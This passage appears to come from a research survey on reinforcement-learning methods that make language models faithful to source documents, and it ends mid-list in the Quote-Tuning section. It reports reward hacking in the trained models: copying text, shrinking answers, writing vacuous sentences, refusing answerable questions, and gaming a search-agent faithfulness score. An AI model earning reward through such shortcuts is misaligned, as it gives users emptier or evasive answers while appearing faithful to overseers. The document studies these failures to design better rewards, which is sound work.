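One approach keeps the checker but uses it to choose DPO pairs. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, sample 1,000 questions with documents for each round of training. The model answers each question once with the document and once without, and training favours the answer written with it. In later steps, the pair consists of an answer from the current model and one from its previous version. A faithfulness detector scores both, and the researchers keep only pairs in which the newer answer scores clearly higher. Since the pairs come from the latest model, this form of DPO can respond to changes during training. After this training, Llama-3-8B also gave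 more attention to the document relative to its own earlier words. (Attention, in this sense, is the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one.)

CANOE, a method from Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, does without a checker altogether. It trains on short questions whose answers a program can verify by matching text. The data comes from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). GPT-4o turns a triple into a passage and a question, and the last item in the triple is the answer. The 10,000 examples are of four kinds:

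- The passage states the answer outright.
- The answer requires a chain of two to four facts.
- The prompt mixes passages about different facts in random order.
- The passage is false, because the researchers swapped the true answer for a similar wrong one.

The false passages make it possible to tell whether a model is using the passage or its stored knowledge. If the passage says Super Mario originated in Brazil, a model that answers from stored knowledge will write "Japan" and lose the reward.

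For each question, the model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. GRPO trains it on the sum of three rewards, each 0 or 1. The accuracy reward is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the stored one. The format reward is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right layout. For the third reward, the program replaces the original passage with the long answer and has the model answer the question again. If the long answer "Super Mario originated in Brazil" leads the model to answer "Brazil", the reward is 1.

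That last reward tests faithfulness only indirectly. It ensures that the long answer contains the needed fact in a usable form, but the answer could also say that Super Mario first appeared in 1975, which the passage doesn't mention, and still lead the model to "Brazil".

Si, Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on 11 tasks. The average score of Llama-3-8B rose from 57.4 to 73.6, compared with 66.6 for OpenAI's o1 and 65.3 for GPT-4o. The average hides a clear split, though:

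| Task | Llama-3-8B | After CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on false passages (ConFiQA) | 58.2 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| Multiple choice on false passages (FaithEval) | 52.0 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Questions with retrieved passages (average of four tasks) | 44.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 64.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| Text simplification (WikiLarge) | 77.1 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

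The trained model easily beats GPT-4o when the passage is false, the case it was trained on. GPT-4o stays ahead with retrieved passages and in all three long-form tasks. The trained model's long-form gains of six to ten points are probably the best guide to ordinary use. They were also measured with MiniCheck, a checker that was not used in training and that counted a response as unfaithful if it contained a single unsupported statement.

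The improvement came from RL, since fine-tuning by imitation on the same 10,000 examples left the average at 56.4. The design of the reward mattered too. When the researchers ran ordinary GRPO on the short questions, the model learned to answer everything with a fragment copied from the passage. Given an article on stand-up comedy to summarise, it wrote "Comedy clubs." GPT-4o's ratings of its long answers averaged 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the full method and 64.3 for the untrained model.

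### Does the reasoning need its own reward?

When a model reasons before it answers and the reward depends only on the answer, GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so a step that misreads the document gets full credit whenever the answer is right. Here, a reasoning step is faithful if the source supports it or it follows logically from the source, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

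Models often reach the right answer even when their reasoning contains unfaithful steps. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning by ten models. Of the pieces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This figure may differ for ordinary output, because the researchers chose cases on which automatic judges disagreed.

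They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO. One set of runs rewarded only the answer. The other added a step-level reward from a small checker that they had trained on labelled reasoning steps. The table gives the average faithfulness of the steps, as judged by Qwen3.5-27B:

| Model size | Before RL | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
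| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding only the answer made the smallest model better at its task but less faithful. On questions that combine several documents, its F1 score rose from 17.7 to 39.1, while the faithfulness of its steps fell by four points. With the step reward, faithfulness rose well above its starting level and F1 reached 40.1. The same pattern is weaker in the 8-billion-parameter model and absent in the 4-billion one.

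The benefit over the untrained model shrinks from 6.9 points at the smallest size to 0.8 at the largest. With Gemma as a second judge, it shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.4. These small differences are hard to trust. Qwen3.5-27B and another Gemma model helped label the data used to train the step checker. When Pham, Le and Luu compared the judges with human labels on their difficult test set, both had F1 scores of only about 75 to 77.

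Step rewards have to be combined with a reward for the whole answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, gave each reasoning sentence +1 if the evidence entailed it, −1 if the evidence contradicted it, and 0 otherwise, then added the average to the reward for a correct answer. They also reversed the advantage for sentences that went against the overall result, so a contradicted sentence in a successful response became less probable and an entailed sentence in a failed one became more probable. Scoring other sentences 0 avoids penalizing filler such as "Wait", but it also fails to penalize invented details that the evidence never mentions, which a faithfulness reward should discourage.

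### Two methods called FaithRL

In February 2026, two groups published different answers to this problem under the same name, FaithRL.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained very small reasoning models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their method checks each sentence of the reasoning with HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard. At the first unsupported sentence, it cuts the reasoning off and has the model continue from the supported part. Both the original and repaired responses are then used in training. If the original gets a reward of −1 and the repaired one gets +1, the sentences they share get an average credit of 0, while training discourages the old ending and encourages the new one. Training can therefore target the point where the reasoning went wrong without anyone having to score that point directly.

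Nie and colleagues also score sentences directly. If the final answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one gets −1. This encourages padding, because a supported sentence earns +1 even if it adds nothing. They therefore subtract a penalty when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and the penalty grows each time the model repeats the same point.

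Results depended heavily on the starting model. The figures below are averages over five sets of questions with documents, and a language model judged whether each answer was supported:

| Model | Measure | Before RL | Answer reward only | FaithRL (Nie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supported answers (%) | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| | Accuracy (F1) | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supported answers (%) | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |
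| | Accuracy (F1) | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, rewarding support mainly avoided the damage that the answer-only reward did. The DeepSeek model improved much more, and its reasoning improved along with its answers. On news questions that it answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%.

Most of the improvement in faithfulness seems to come from cutting and restarting, which directly compares a bad continuation with a better one, rather than from scoring each sentence. With sentence scores but without cutting and restarting, the DeepSeek model gave supported answers 67.2% of the time, barely more than before training, though its accuracy still rose to 54.3.

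Nie and colleagues tested whether unsupported reasoning matters when the final answer is correct. For each such example, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the unsupported steps and kept the one that caused the most errors. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. Because of this selection, the rates are close to a worst case. Even so, the misreadings were evidently more than loose wording, since the models repeated them when asked.

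Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization*, used the name FaithRL for a method that also teaches models when to decline. They first measure how often the untrained model is right, x₀, and how often it gives a wrong answer, y₀. During training, a correct response earns +y₀, a wrong answer earns −x₀, and declining a question that the documents do answer earns 0. (Declining counts as correct when the documents lack the answer.)

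Llama-3.1-8B, for example, started at 54.1% correct and 32.8% wrong on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents. At those rates, the reward would be 0.328 for a correct answer and -0.541 for a wrong one. On an answerable question, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has more than a 62% chance of being right. That threshold would be higher for a model that started with more correct and fewer wrong answers.

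The other half of the method assigns credit to individual steps. A verifier checks whether each step relies only on the passages that the dataset marks as necessary. Training then makes the steps that pass more probable if the response has a positive advantage, and the steps that fail less probable if the advantage is negative. It leaves the remaining steps alone, whereas Li and Ng's method would reverse the advantage's sign for them. The check is stricter than a test of support, because a step that accurately quotes an irrelevant passage fails. It also requires someone to have marked the necessary passages, and ordinary documents lack these marks.

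Gui and colleagues' FaithRL raised Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers from 62.3% to 84.3% and cut its wrong answers from 30.4% to 9.8%, averaged over three sets of questions. GRPO with a plain reward for correctness reached 80.7% correct and 16.1% wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods gave about the same share of correct answers, but FaithRL gave about half as many wrong ones, 7.3% compared with 14.4%. Gui and colleagues also tested Li and Ng's method, which had inconsistent effects. It cut Llama's wrong answers to 11.8% but raised Qwen's slightly, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

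During training, the share of Qwen's steps that relied on the marked evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while it barely moved under plain GRPO. Because the method directly rewards this reliance, final answers give better evidence for crediting steps. The reward for declining did most to prevent wrong answers. Used alone, it cut Qwen's wrong answers to 8.8%, but correct answers fell to 79.8%. Adding the step credit brought correct answers back to 82.4% and lowered wrong ones a little further.

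### Search agents

A model that runs its own searches can go wrong in more places. It thinks, writes a query, reads the results, thinks again and eventually answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, checks three connections between these steps: whether each query follows from the thinking before it, whether the thinking after a search uses what the search found, and whether the final thinking supports the answer.

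The weak link was the use of search results. Search-R1, an agent trained only to give correct answers, nearly always searched for what its reasoning called for. But on HotpotQA, another set of multi-document questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 56% of its thinking after a search was grounded in the results. A version that also earned a reward for correct formatting answered about as accurately, yet its score fell to 24%. It had learned to go straight to the next query without discussing what it had found. (This score therefore counts ignoring the evidence as a failure, as well as misreporting it.)

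Xu and colleagues retrained the agent with small extra rewards for faithful thinking. In the best version, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and faithful use of search results earned 0.05. A 14-billion-parameter model, trained to reproduce labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored faithfulness. Averaged over seven sets of questions, faithful use of results rose from 60.8% to 69.7% and correct answers from 43.1% to 44.7%. The faithfulness gain is less convincing because the same 14-billion-parameter model measured it. That model's judgments matched a human annotator's on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from Search-R1, not from an agent trained on its scores.

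The researchers added the faithfulness reward only after the first pass through the data. When they used it from the start, faithfulness reached 76.6% but correct answers stayed at 43.3%. They think the agent hacked the reward by settling on reasoning that scored well for faithfulness without first exploring ways to find the answer. A larger faithfulness reward also made the agent worse at its task.

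Nearly all of this evidence on reasoning comes from questions with short answers, where a single misread fact can make the answer wrong. The case for supervising the reasoning is weaker for long answers, where it added little in a December 2025 experiment covered later.

### How far the results carry

WebGPT and GopherCite were very large models for their time, and people judged their answers. The later trials trained smaller models, the largest with 14 billion parameters and most with 8 billion or fewer. The gains also tend to be smallest where the starting model was already faithful, as with Roit and colleagues' Reddit summaries, Qwen3-1.7B and the 8-billion-parameter model in *GRACE*. The strongest current models might therefore gain less from the same rewards. But the leading models on FACTS Grounding still fail about a quarter of its long-document requests, so they have room to improve.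 None of these trials trained models on documents of that length.

Roit and colleagues are also the only ones in this later group to report human ratings of the trained model's output. The others evaluate it with checkers or language models, some of them closely related to the source of the reward. A reader who saw only the classifier's result for Roit and colleagues' best model would wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

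Training was also short. CANOE used 10,000 examples, Nie and colleagues used 8,000, and Gui and colleagues used 15,000 for the run in which they tracked faithful steps. Several of the models still learned a shortcut, and the researchers had to change the reward to prevent it. Longer training on the same reward would give a model more time to learn others.

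## How do models earn the reward without becoming more faithful?

A sentence copied from the source is almost certain to be supported by it, so a model can earn a higher faithfulness reward by copying more. Its answers then contain fewer errors, but the model is no better at putting the source into its own words, which is usually what people want from a summary or an explanation.

Researchers already knew of this connection between copying and faithfulness from work on automatic summaries. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) asked people to rate whether sentences from several summarisation systems were faithful, leaving out any sentence that repeated all or part of a single source sentence. When one system, BERTSUM, was trained on news articles with bullet-point highlights, about 39% of the three-word sequences in its sentences were new, and 95% of ratings called the sentences faithful.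 When it was trained on XSum, 98% of the sequences were new and only 61% of ratings called the sentences faithful. Many of XSum's example summaries contain unsupported content, which probably exaggerates the effect. Copying also isn't the only factor, since an older system trained on the highlights produced only 13% new sequences, yet just 70% of ratings called its sentences faithful.

The literature calls this the trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness. An abstractive summary rewords its source, and an extractive one lifts text from it.

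### Comparing systems that copy equally

A method that makes summaries more faithful may have taught the model to reword more carefully, or only to copy more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing each system with a control that copies just as much but was not specially trained for faithfulness. They call the difference "effective faithfulness".

One of their tests used Gigaword, a collection of about 4 million news headlines, each paired with the first sentence of its article. They sorted the headlines into four groups by the share of their words that also appeared in the article, and fine-tuned a small language model, BART, on each group. In the headlines these four models wrote, 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of the words came from the article. People rated the faithfulness of 200 headlines from each model, and the share of favourable ratings rose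 with copying, from 71.8% to 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%. A line through these four points gives the faithfulness to expect from a system at each level of copying.

The table compares other systems with that line (the expected scores assume that it is straight between neighbouring points):

| System | Words also in article (%) | Rated faithful (%) | Expected at that level of copying (%) | Difference |
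|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, and DAE training uses only the words that a checker labels as consistent with the article. Both methods scored about three to four points higher on faithfulness than ordinary fine-tuning, but neither beat the controls, which were simply trained on headlines that copy more from the article.

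Ladhak and colleagues go further and attribute most of the improvement to copying. Their Gigaword figures don't clearly support that. Going from 76.1% to 79.6% copying should add less than a point, and loss truncation added nearly four. (With 200 headlines per system, differences of a point or two may also be noise.)

The researchers' own method, the selector, took one headline from each of the four controls and chose the least copied one that a checker accepted. When human ratings replaced the checker, the selected headlines scored 98.0% for faithfulness, with only 63.6% of their words from the article. So at least one of the four headlines was nearly always faithful, and often it was a freely worded one. A model can evidently reword an article and stay faithful, but a reward for support does little to train it to do both.

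### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues studied the same problem in RL, using long answers based on retrieved passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker finds supported, and s_a the share of authored ones. The basic reward, the share of all sentences that are supported, is then

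R = (n_c · s_c + n_a · s_a) / n

Writing ρ for the copied share, n_c/n, gives

R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences are supported more often than sentences the model writes itself, the reward rises linearly with the share of sentences copied. Suppose the source supports 98% of copied sentences (s_c = 0.98) and 90% of the model's own (s_a = 0.90). With a fifth of the sentences copied, the reward is 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.916. With four fifths copied, it is 0.964, though the model's own sentences are no more reliable. To reach 0.964 while still copying only a fifth, the model would have to cut the error rate of its own sentences from 10% to 4%, which is much harder than copying more.

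The real gap in rejection rates between sentences a model writes itself and those it copies is often wider. ASQA is a set of factual questions that call for long answers. When Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, answered them, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. On ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations, the checker rejected 23.9% of the model's own sentences and 3.0% of the copied ones. Models' own sentences were rejected more often for all four models and all four sets of questions that Pham and colleagues examined.

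Godbole and Jia found that checkers favour wording close to the source, but that does not explain the whole gap. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the errors, 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. A model can therefore hack the reward by copying even when the checker makes no mistakes, so a more accurate checker would not remove the incentive.

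The incentive to copy also exists without RL. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, the chosen answers contained more copied text than average for every model and every set of questions.

### What models learned from the reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the basic reward in several ways. They prompted it to answer in its own words, so copying violated its instructions. The table shows the results on ASQA. "Vacuous" is the share of supported authored sentences that the question alone supports, and "expected answers" is the share of the dataset's short answers that appear in the model's text.

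| Training | Reward | Words copied (%) | Length (words) | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) | Expected answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
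| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO gave the highest reward and some of the worst answers. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't explain all of the increase in reward, because an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score only about 96 at the untrained model's error rates. The model must also have learned to choose safer sentences and leave out the rest.

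Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, learned a different shortcut. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." If someone asks who sang a particular song, the second sentence is supported, but the person already knew it. The reward reached 99.8 while the share of expected answers fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. The share of copied words also fell, from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer who checked only for copying would have thought training had gone well.

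The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. A stronger penalty would not solve this. With β as the price of drift, the ideal solution to the penalised objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04. For two answers with the rewards from the earlier example, 0.964 and 0.916, training then multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by exp(0.048/0.04), or about 3.3. Doubling β reduces this factor to 1.8 whether the extra reward came from copying or from better writing, so a stronger penalty weakens the shortcut and the intended improvement equally.

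For the copy penalty, Pham and colleagues multiplied the copied share of an answer by the gap between s_c and s_a and subtracted the result from the answer's reward, so that a copied sentence should earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. A typical refusal was "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." Such refusals copy nothing, and the checker must have accepted most of them as supported, or the average reward could not have reached 92.0. Across all the models and question sets that Pham and colleagues tested, 47% of the refusals after this training were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

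DPO increased copying because better-supported answers tend to copy more. It still increased copying, though by less, when the researchers used only pairs of answers with nearly equal copying. Preferring better-supported answers also favors authored sentences that stay close to the passages' wording, because the checker accepts 91% of the closest ones, compared with 75% of the furthest.

### Credit for the whole answer

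GRPO makes the problem worse because it assigns the whole answer's advantage to every sentence, as it does with reasoning steps. A copied sentence becomes more probable if it appears in a high-scoring answer, and a good sentence that the model wrote itself becomes less probable if it appears in a low-scoring one.

Pham and colleagues counted how often this happens, using samples from the untrained models. They included only sentences from answers whose reward differed from the group's average, since GRPO ignores the others. GRPO would have encouraged 75.5% of the useful sentences (those that were authored, supported and not vacuous), but also 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. It would have encouraged only 20.7% of the unsupported authored sentences. GRPO can therefore steer a model away from risky sentences, but it barely distinguishes a copied sentence from a well-written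 one.

The algorithm used to train a model on a reward can change how much the model copies. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, trained a small dialogue model to reply using a given sentence of background knowledge. The reward summed scores for faithfulness, fluency, engagement and diversity. With an algorithm called Reward GOLD, the average length of a copied stretch rose from 5.4 to 7.3 words. With a version of their own algorithm, A-LoL, it fell to 3.4, and the faithfulness score was higher (0.91 compared with 0.79). Both algorithms trained on the same human-written replies, but A-LoL discarded those that scored below what the starting model was expected to achieve. The experiment doesn't show how much that step mattered. Since neither algorithm scores new samples from the model during training, the model had less chance to discover shortcuts than it would under GRPO.

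### Authored-sentence credit

Pham and colleagues' solution, authored-sentence credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the way GRPO assigns it. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Fewer than half of its words are copied.
- The checker does not find it supported when given the question in place of the passages, which rules out vacuous sentences.
- The checker finds it supported by the passages.

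The credit for a sentence that passes depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln κ

The threshold κ is 0.5. A sentence with a probability of 0.51 earns 0.03, one at 0.9 earns 0.85 and one at 0.99 earns 0.99.

ASC then pools the sentences from all sampled answers to a question. It scores each sentence against this pool, as GRPO scores each answer against its group.

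Suppose someone gives a model the Everest leaflet and asks, "Who first climbed Everest, and how?" The model samples two answers, A and B. The probabilities used to calculate the credits are invented.

| Answer | Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage, ASC | Advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay made the first ascent of Everest in May 1953. | Copied | 0 | −0.81 | +1 |
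| A | Someone has climbed Everest. | Vacuous | 0 | −0.81 | +1 |
| A | The two men approached from Tibet. | Passes, p = 0.97 | 0.96 | +1.34 | +1 |
| B | In spring 1953 the pair got to the summit. | Passes, p = 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.10 | −1 |
| B | John Hunt led the expedition. | Unsupported | 0 | −0.81 | −1 |

GRPO encourages everything in answer A and discourages everything in B. ASC encourages the two sentences that the model wrote itself and the leaflet supports. Any sentence that fails a test gets the lowest advantage in the pool, which is negative if some other sentence earned credit. A refusal therefore gains nothing if the checker marks it as vacuous or unsupported. ASC needs one more checker call for each authored sentence, but no extra model.

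(The example also shows an oddity. The copied sentence is the best one for the reader, since it names the climbers, and ASC discourages it. The model has to learn to give the names in a sentence of its own.)

### How well authored-sentence credit works

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested them on those two collections and three others, which makes 20 combinations of model and question set. The main judge of support was Gemma-4-31B, which played no part in training. All the methods in this comparison included the KL penalty. The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five sets:

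| Training | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied (%) | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 4.9 |
| Basic reward | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| Basic reward with copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Reward for each supported sentence | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 0.2 |

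The copy penalty had by far the lowest error rate, but only because the model wrote almost nothing. ASC reduced errors while the model wrote more sentences of its own. In the median case across the 20 combinations, it cut the error rate of authored sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. It did not increase copying, vacuous sentences or refusals in any combination. The other three methods increased at least one of these, or substantially shortened the answers, in 55 of their 60 results.

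Human annotators also found an improvement, but it appears smaller. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they read one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's figures imply a 38% reduction for the same model and question set.

Fewer errors did not make the answers clearly better overall. Counting ties as half, ASC's answers won 51.0% of comparisons with the untrained model's when Gemma was the judge and 49.1% when the judge came from another model family. Two human annotators compared 75 pairs and preferred ASC's answer in 22, the untrained model's in 12 and neither in the rest. The other methods did worse. Models trained on the basic reward won only about 43% of comparisons with the untrained models, even though they earned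 a higher reward than ASC.

The researchers removed one part of ASC at a time to see what each contributes. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33.3% of its words, more than before training. Without the vacuity test, its error rate on ExpertQA, the set of specialists' questions, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. When they went back to giving the whole answer one advantage, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences, but its error rate rose on four of the five sets. Scoring each sentence separately is not enough by itself. The method in the "each supported sentence" row does this without the copy test or the vacuity test, and it increased copying in all 20 combinations.

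### What the three tests miss

The copy test compares only strings of words. If a model changed every fifth word of a copied sentence, no run of five words would match and the sentence would count as fully authored. Pham and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, after ASC training, fewer authored sentences fell just below the copying threshold (9.2%, down from 11.3%) and close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. So the models didn't exploit the weakness, but they trained for only 922 steps. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, might exploit it.

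None of the tests measures whether a sentence is relevant, so a model can earn the ASC reward by padding its answer with true but irrelevant statements. Other factuality rewards have the same weakness. When someone asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the ASC model gave the tax rules correctly and then described how the lottery pays out its jackpots over 30 years.

ASC can also discourage correct refusals. Before training, the models refused 575 questions, and Gemma judged 85% of them unanswerable from the passages. After ASC training, the models answered most of the unanswerable questions. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in these answers were unsupported, so the models mostly wrote statements that the passages supported but that did not answer the question. Gemma preferred the original refusals, giving ASC a win rate of only 32% on these questions. Pham and colleagues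 suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals but did not test this.

The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and each competing method had only one training run per model. The strongest current models make fewer errors when they write their own sentences, which narrows the gap between s_c and s_a. This weakens the incentive to copy but doesn't remove it as long as copying is safer.

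### The case for copying

Some researchers treat copying as the solution. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that among six models that answered the same questions in RAGTruth, those that copied more hallucinated less. A reader can also check a copied passage by searching for it in the source. This matters in medicine, one of their main examples, because a patient may be unable to tell whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning.

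The Copy-Paste method starts with prompts that produce answers containing a lot of copied text. One prompt has the model select relevant sentences and put them in order. Another lets it add transitions of up to 15 words between them. A third has one copy of the model write an answer and another review it, repeating until enough of the text is copied or five rounds have passed. Checkers and a judge model then filter and rank the answers, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best of these over ordinary ones. When the correct answer to a question is known, the researchers add it to the end of the preferred response and add wrong answers to some of the rejected ones.

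Copy-Paste used only 365 training questions. On the part of FaithEval with false passages, Llama-3-8B trained with Copy-Paste chose the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 71.4% when trained with CANOE. This comparison favors Copy-Paste, because 241 of its training questions came from FaithEval, though the test used only the remaining ones. ConFiQA provides better evidence because Copy-Paste did not train on it. On three kinds of ConFiQA questions with false passages, Copy-Paste scored between 81% and 87%, and CANOE between 64% and 67%.

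These tests mostly measure whether a model relies on the passage when choosing an answer, so they don't show that copying text improves long answers. Copying does seem to help, since training on ordinary responses that had passed the same filters worked less well. But when the researchers stopped adding the correct answers to the preferred responses, accuracy often fell close to the untrained model's. Much of the improvement therefore came from teaching the model to give the passage's answer.

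Copying also has to be selective. CoCoLex, an earlier method that steers a model towards the source's words as it writes, produced responses that were 99% copied. On FaithEval, only 18% of them contained the expected answer. Copy-Paste's responses were 84% copied and did so 37% of the time. (The expected answers there are long, and the test requires an exact match, so scores are low for every method.)

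Accurately copied sentences can still mislead when a model joins them. Durmus and colleagues describe an article about the world's oldest person, who was born on 5 March 1898 and had just died. A summary used the article's own phrases to say that she died on that date. Long and colleagues saw a related problem with the prompt that adds transitions. For three of the four models tested, it scored higher with two checkers than a plain instruction to rely on the context, but a judge model that checked for distorted facts and false connections ranked it lower. The two checkers apparently scored the copied words as faithful without detecting some of what the transitions implied.

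Whether copying is desirable depends on what the reader will do with the answer. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people rated answers that ranged from pure extracts to free rewording. The most freely worded answers scored more than three times as high for perceived usefulness as the extracts. But citation coverage, a measure of how much of an answer its citations support, fell by more than half, and people took three times as long to check a cited sentence as a quoted one.

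Copying therefore makes sense when the exact wording matters or the reader has to verify every statement, as when a lawyer asks about a termination clause or a nurse checks a dose. It works best when one part of the source answers the question directly. On medical research questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, Copy-Paste raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the experts had at first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. Long and colleagues suggest that in such cases there may be no passage that settles the question. They also acknowledge that their method can reproduce the source's errors word for word and assumes that the source contains the answer.

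Copying works poorly for a reader who wants several documents combined or a technical report explained in plain language. The sentences this reader needs do not appear in the source in the same form, and the model will get better at writing them only if the reward credits them.

Pham and colleagues seem too generous to plain faithfulness rewards when they concede that these already provide verbatim quotation where it is preferred. Plain GRPO made Qwen3.5-9B quote more, but it also cut the answers to 14 words and lost more than a third of the expected content. A lawyer who wants the termination clause needs all of it, including the exceptions, but leaving them out doesn't lower the share of supported sentences.

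## Can a model be rewarded for staying close to its training text?

Some researchers have made copying from the training text the goal, although copying is a shortcut when a model should be explaining a document in its own words. Language models memorise some of their training text, including parts of reliable works such as Wikipedia. If training rewarded a model for repeating the reliable parts word for word, a reader could verify an answer by looking the words up. Nobody would need a checker to judge whether a source supports a claim, because a simple program can check whether two strings match.

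In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) turned this proposal into a method called Quote-Tuning. They argue that citations don't solve the problem, because a model can cite an irrelevant page or misreport a relevant one, and someone has to read the page to find out.

### How Quote-Tuning works

The model answers from stored knowledge, with no document in the prompt. Training favours answers that share more wording with the Wikipedia articles in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The measure of shared wording is QUIP, short for Quoted Information Precision. For an answer x and a corpus C,

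QUIP(x) = (25-character strings in x that occur in C) ÷ (all 25-character strings in x)

The strings overlap, so an answer of L characters contains L − 24 of them.

Suppose the whole corpus is the sentence "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay were the first people to climb Everest." A model writes the same sentence with "scale" in place of "climb". Its answer has 73 characters and therefore 49 overlapping strings of 25 characters. The first 35 match the corpus because they end before the changed word, while the other 14 include at least one letter of "scale" and don't match. The QUIP score is 35 ÷ 49, or about 71%.

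Searching all of Wikipedia for every string would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a new string, the program computes its positions and checks the bits there. If any bit is 0, the string is not in the corpus, and if all are 1, it almost certainly is, though other strings may have set the same bits by chance. The filter is small and fast because it doesn't keep the text, but this also means it can't be used to find where in Wikipedia a string occurs.

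Training has four steps:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia.
2. A program computes the QUIP score of each answer.
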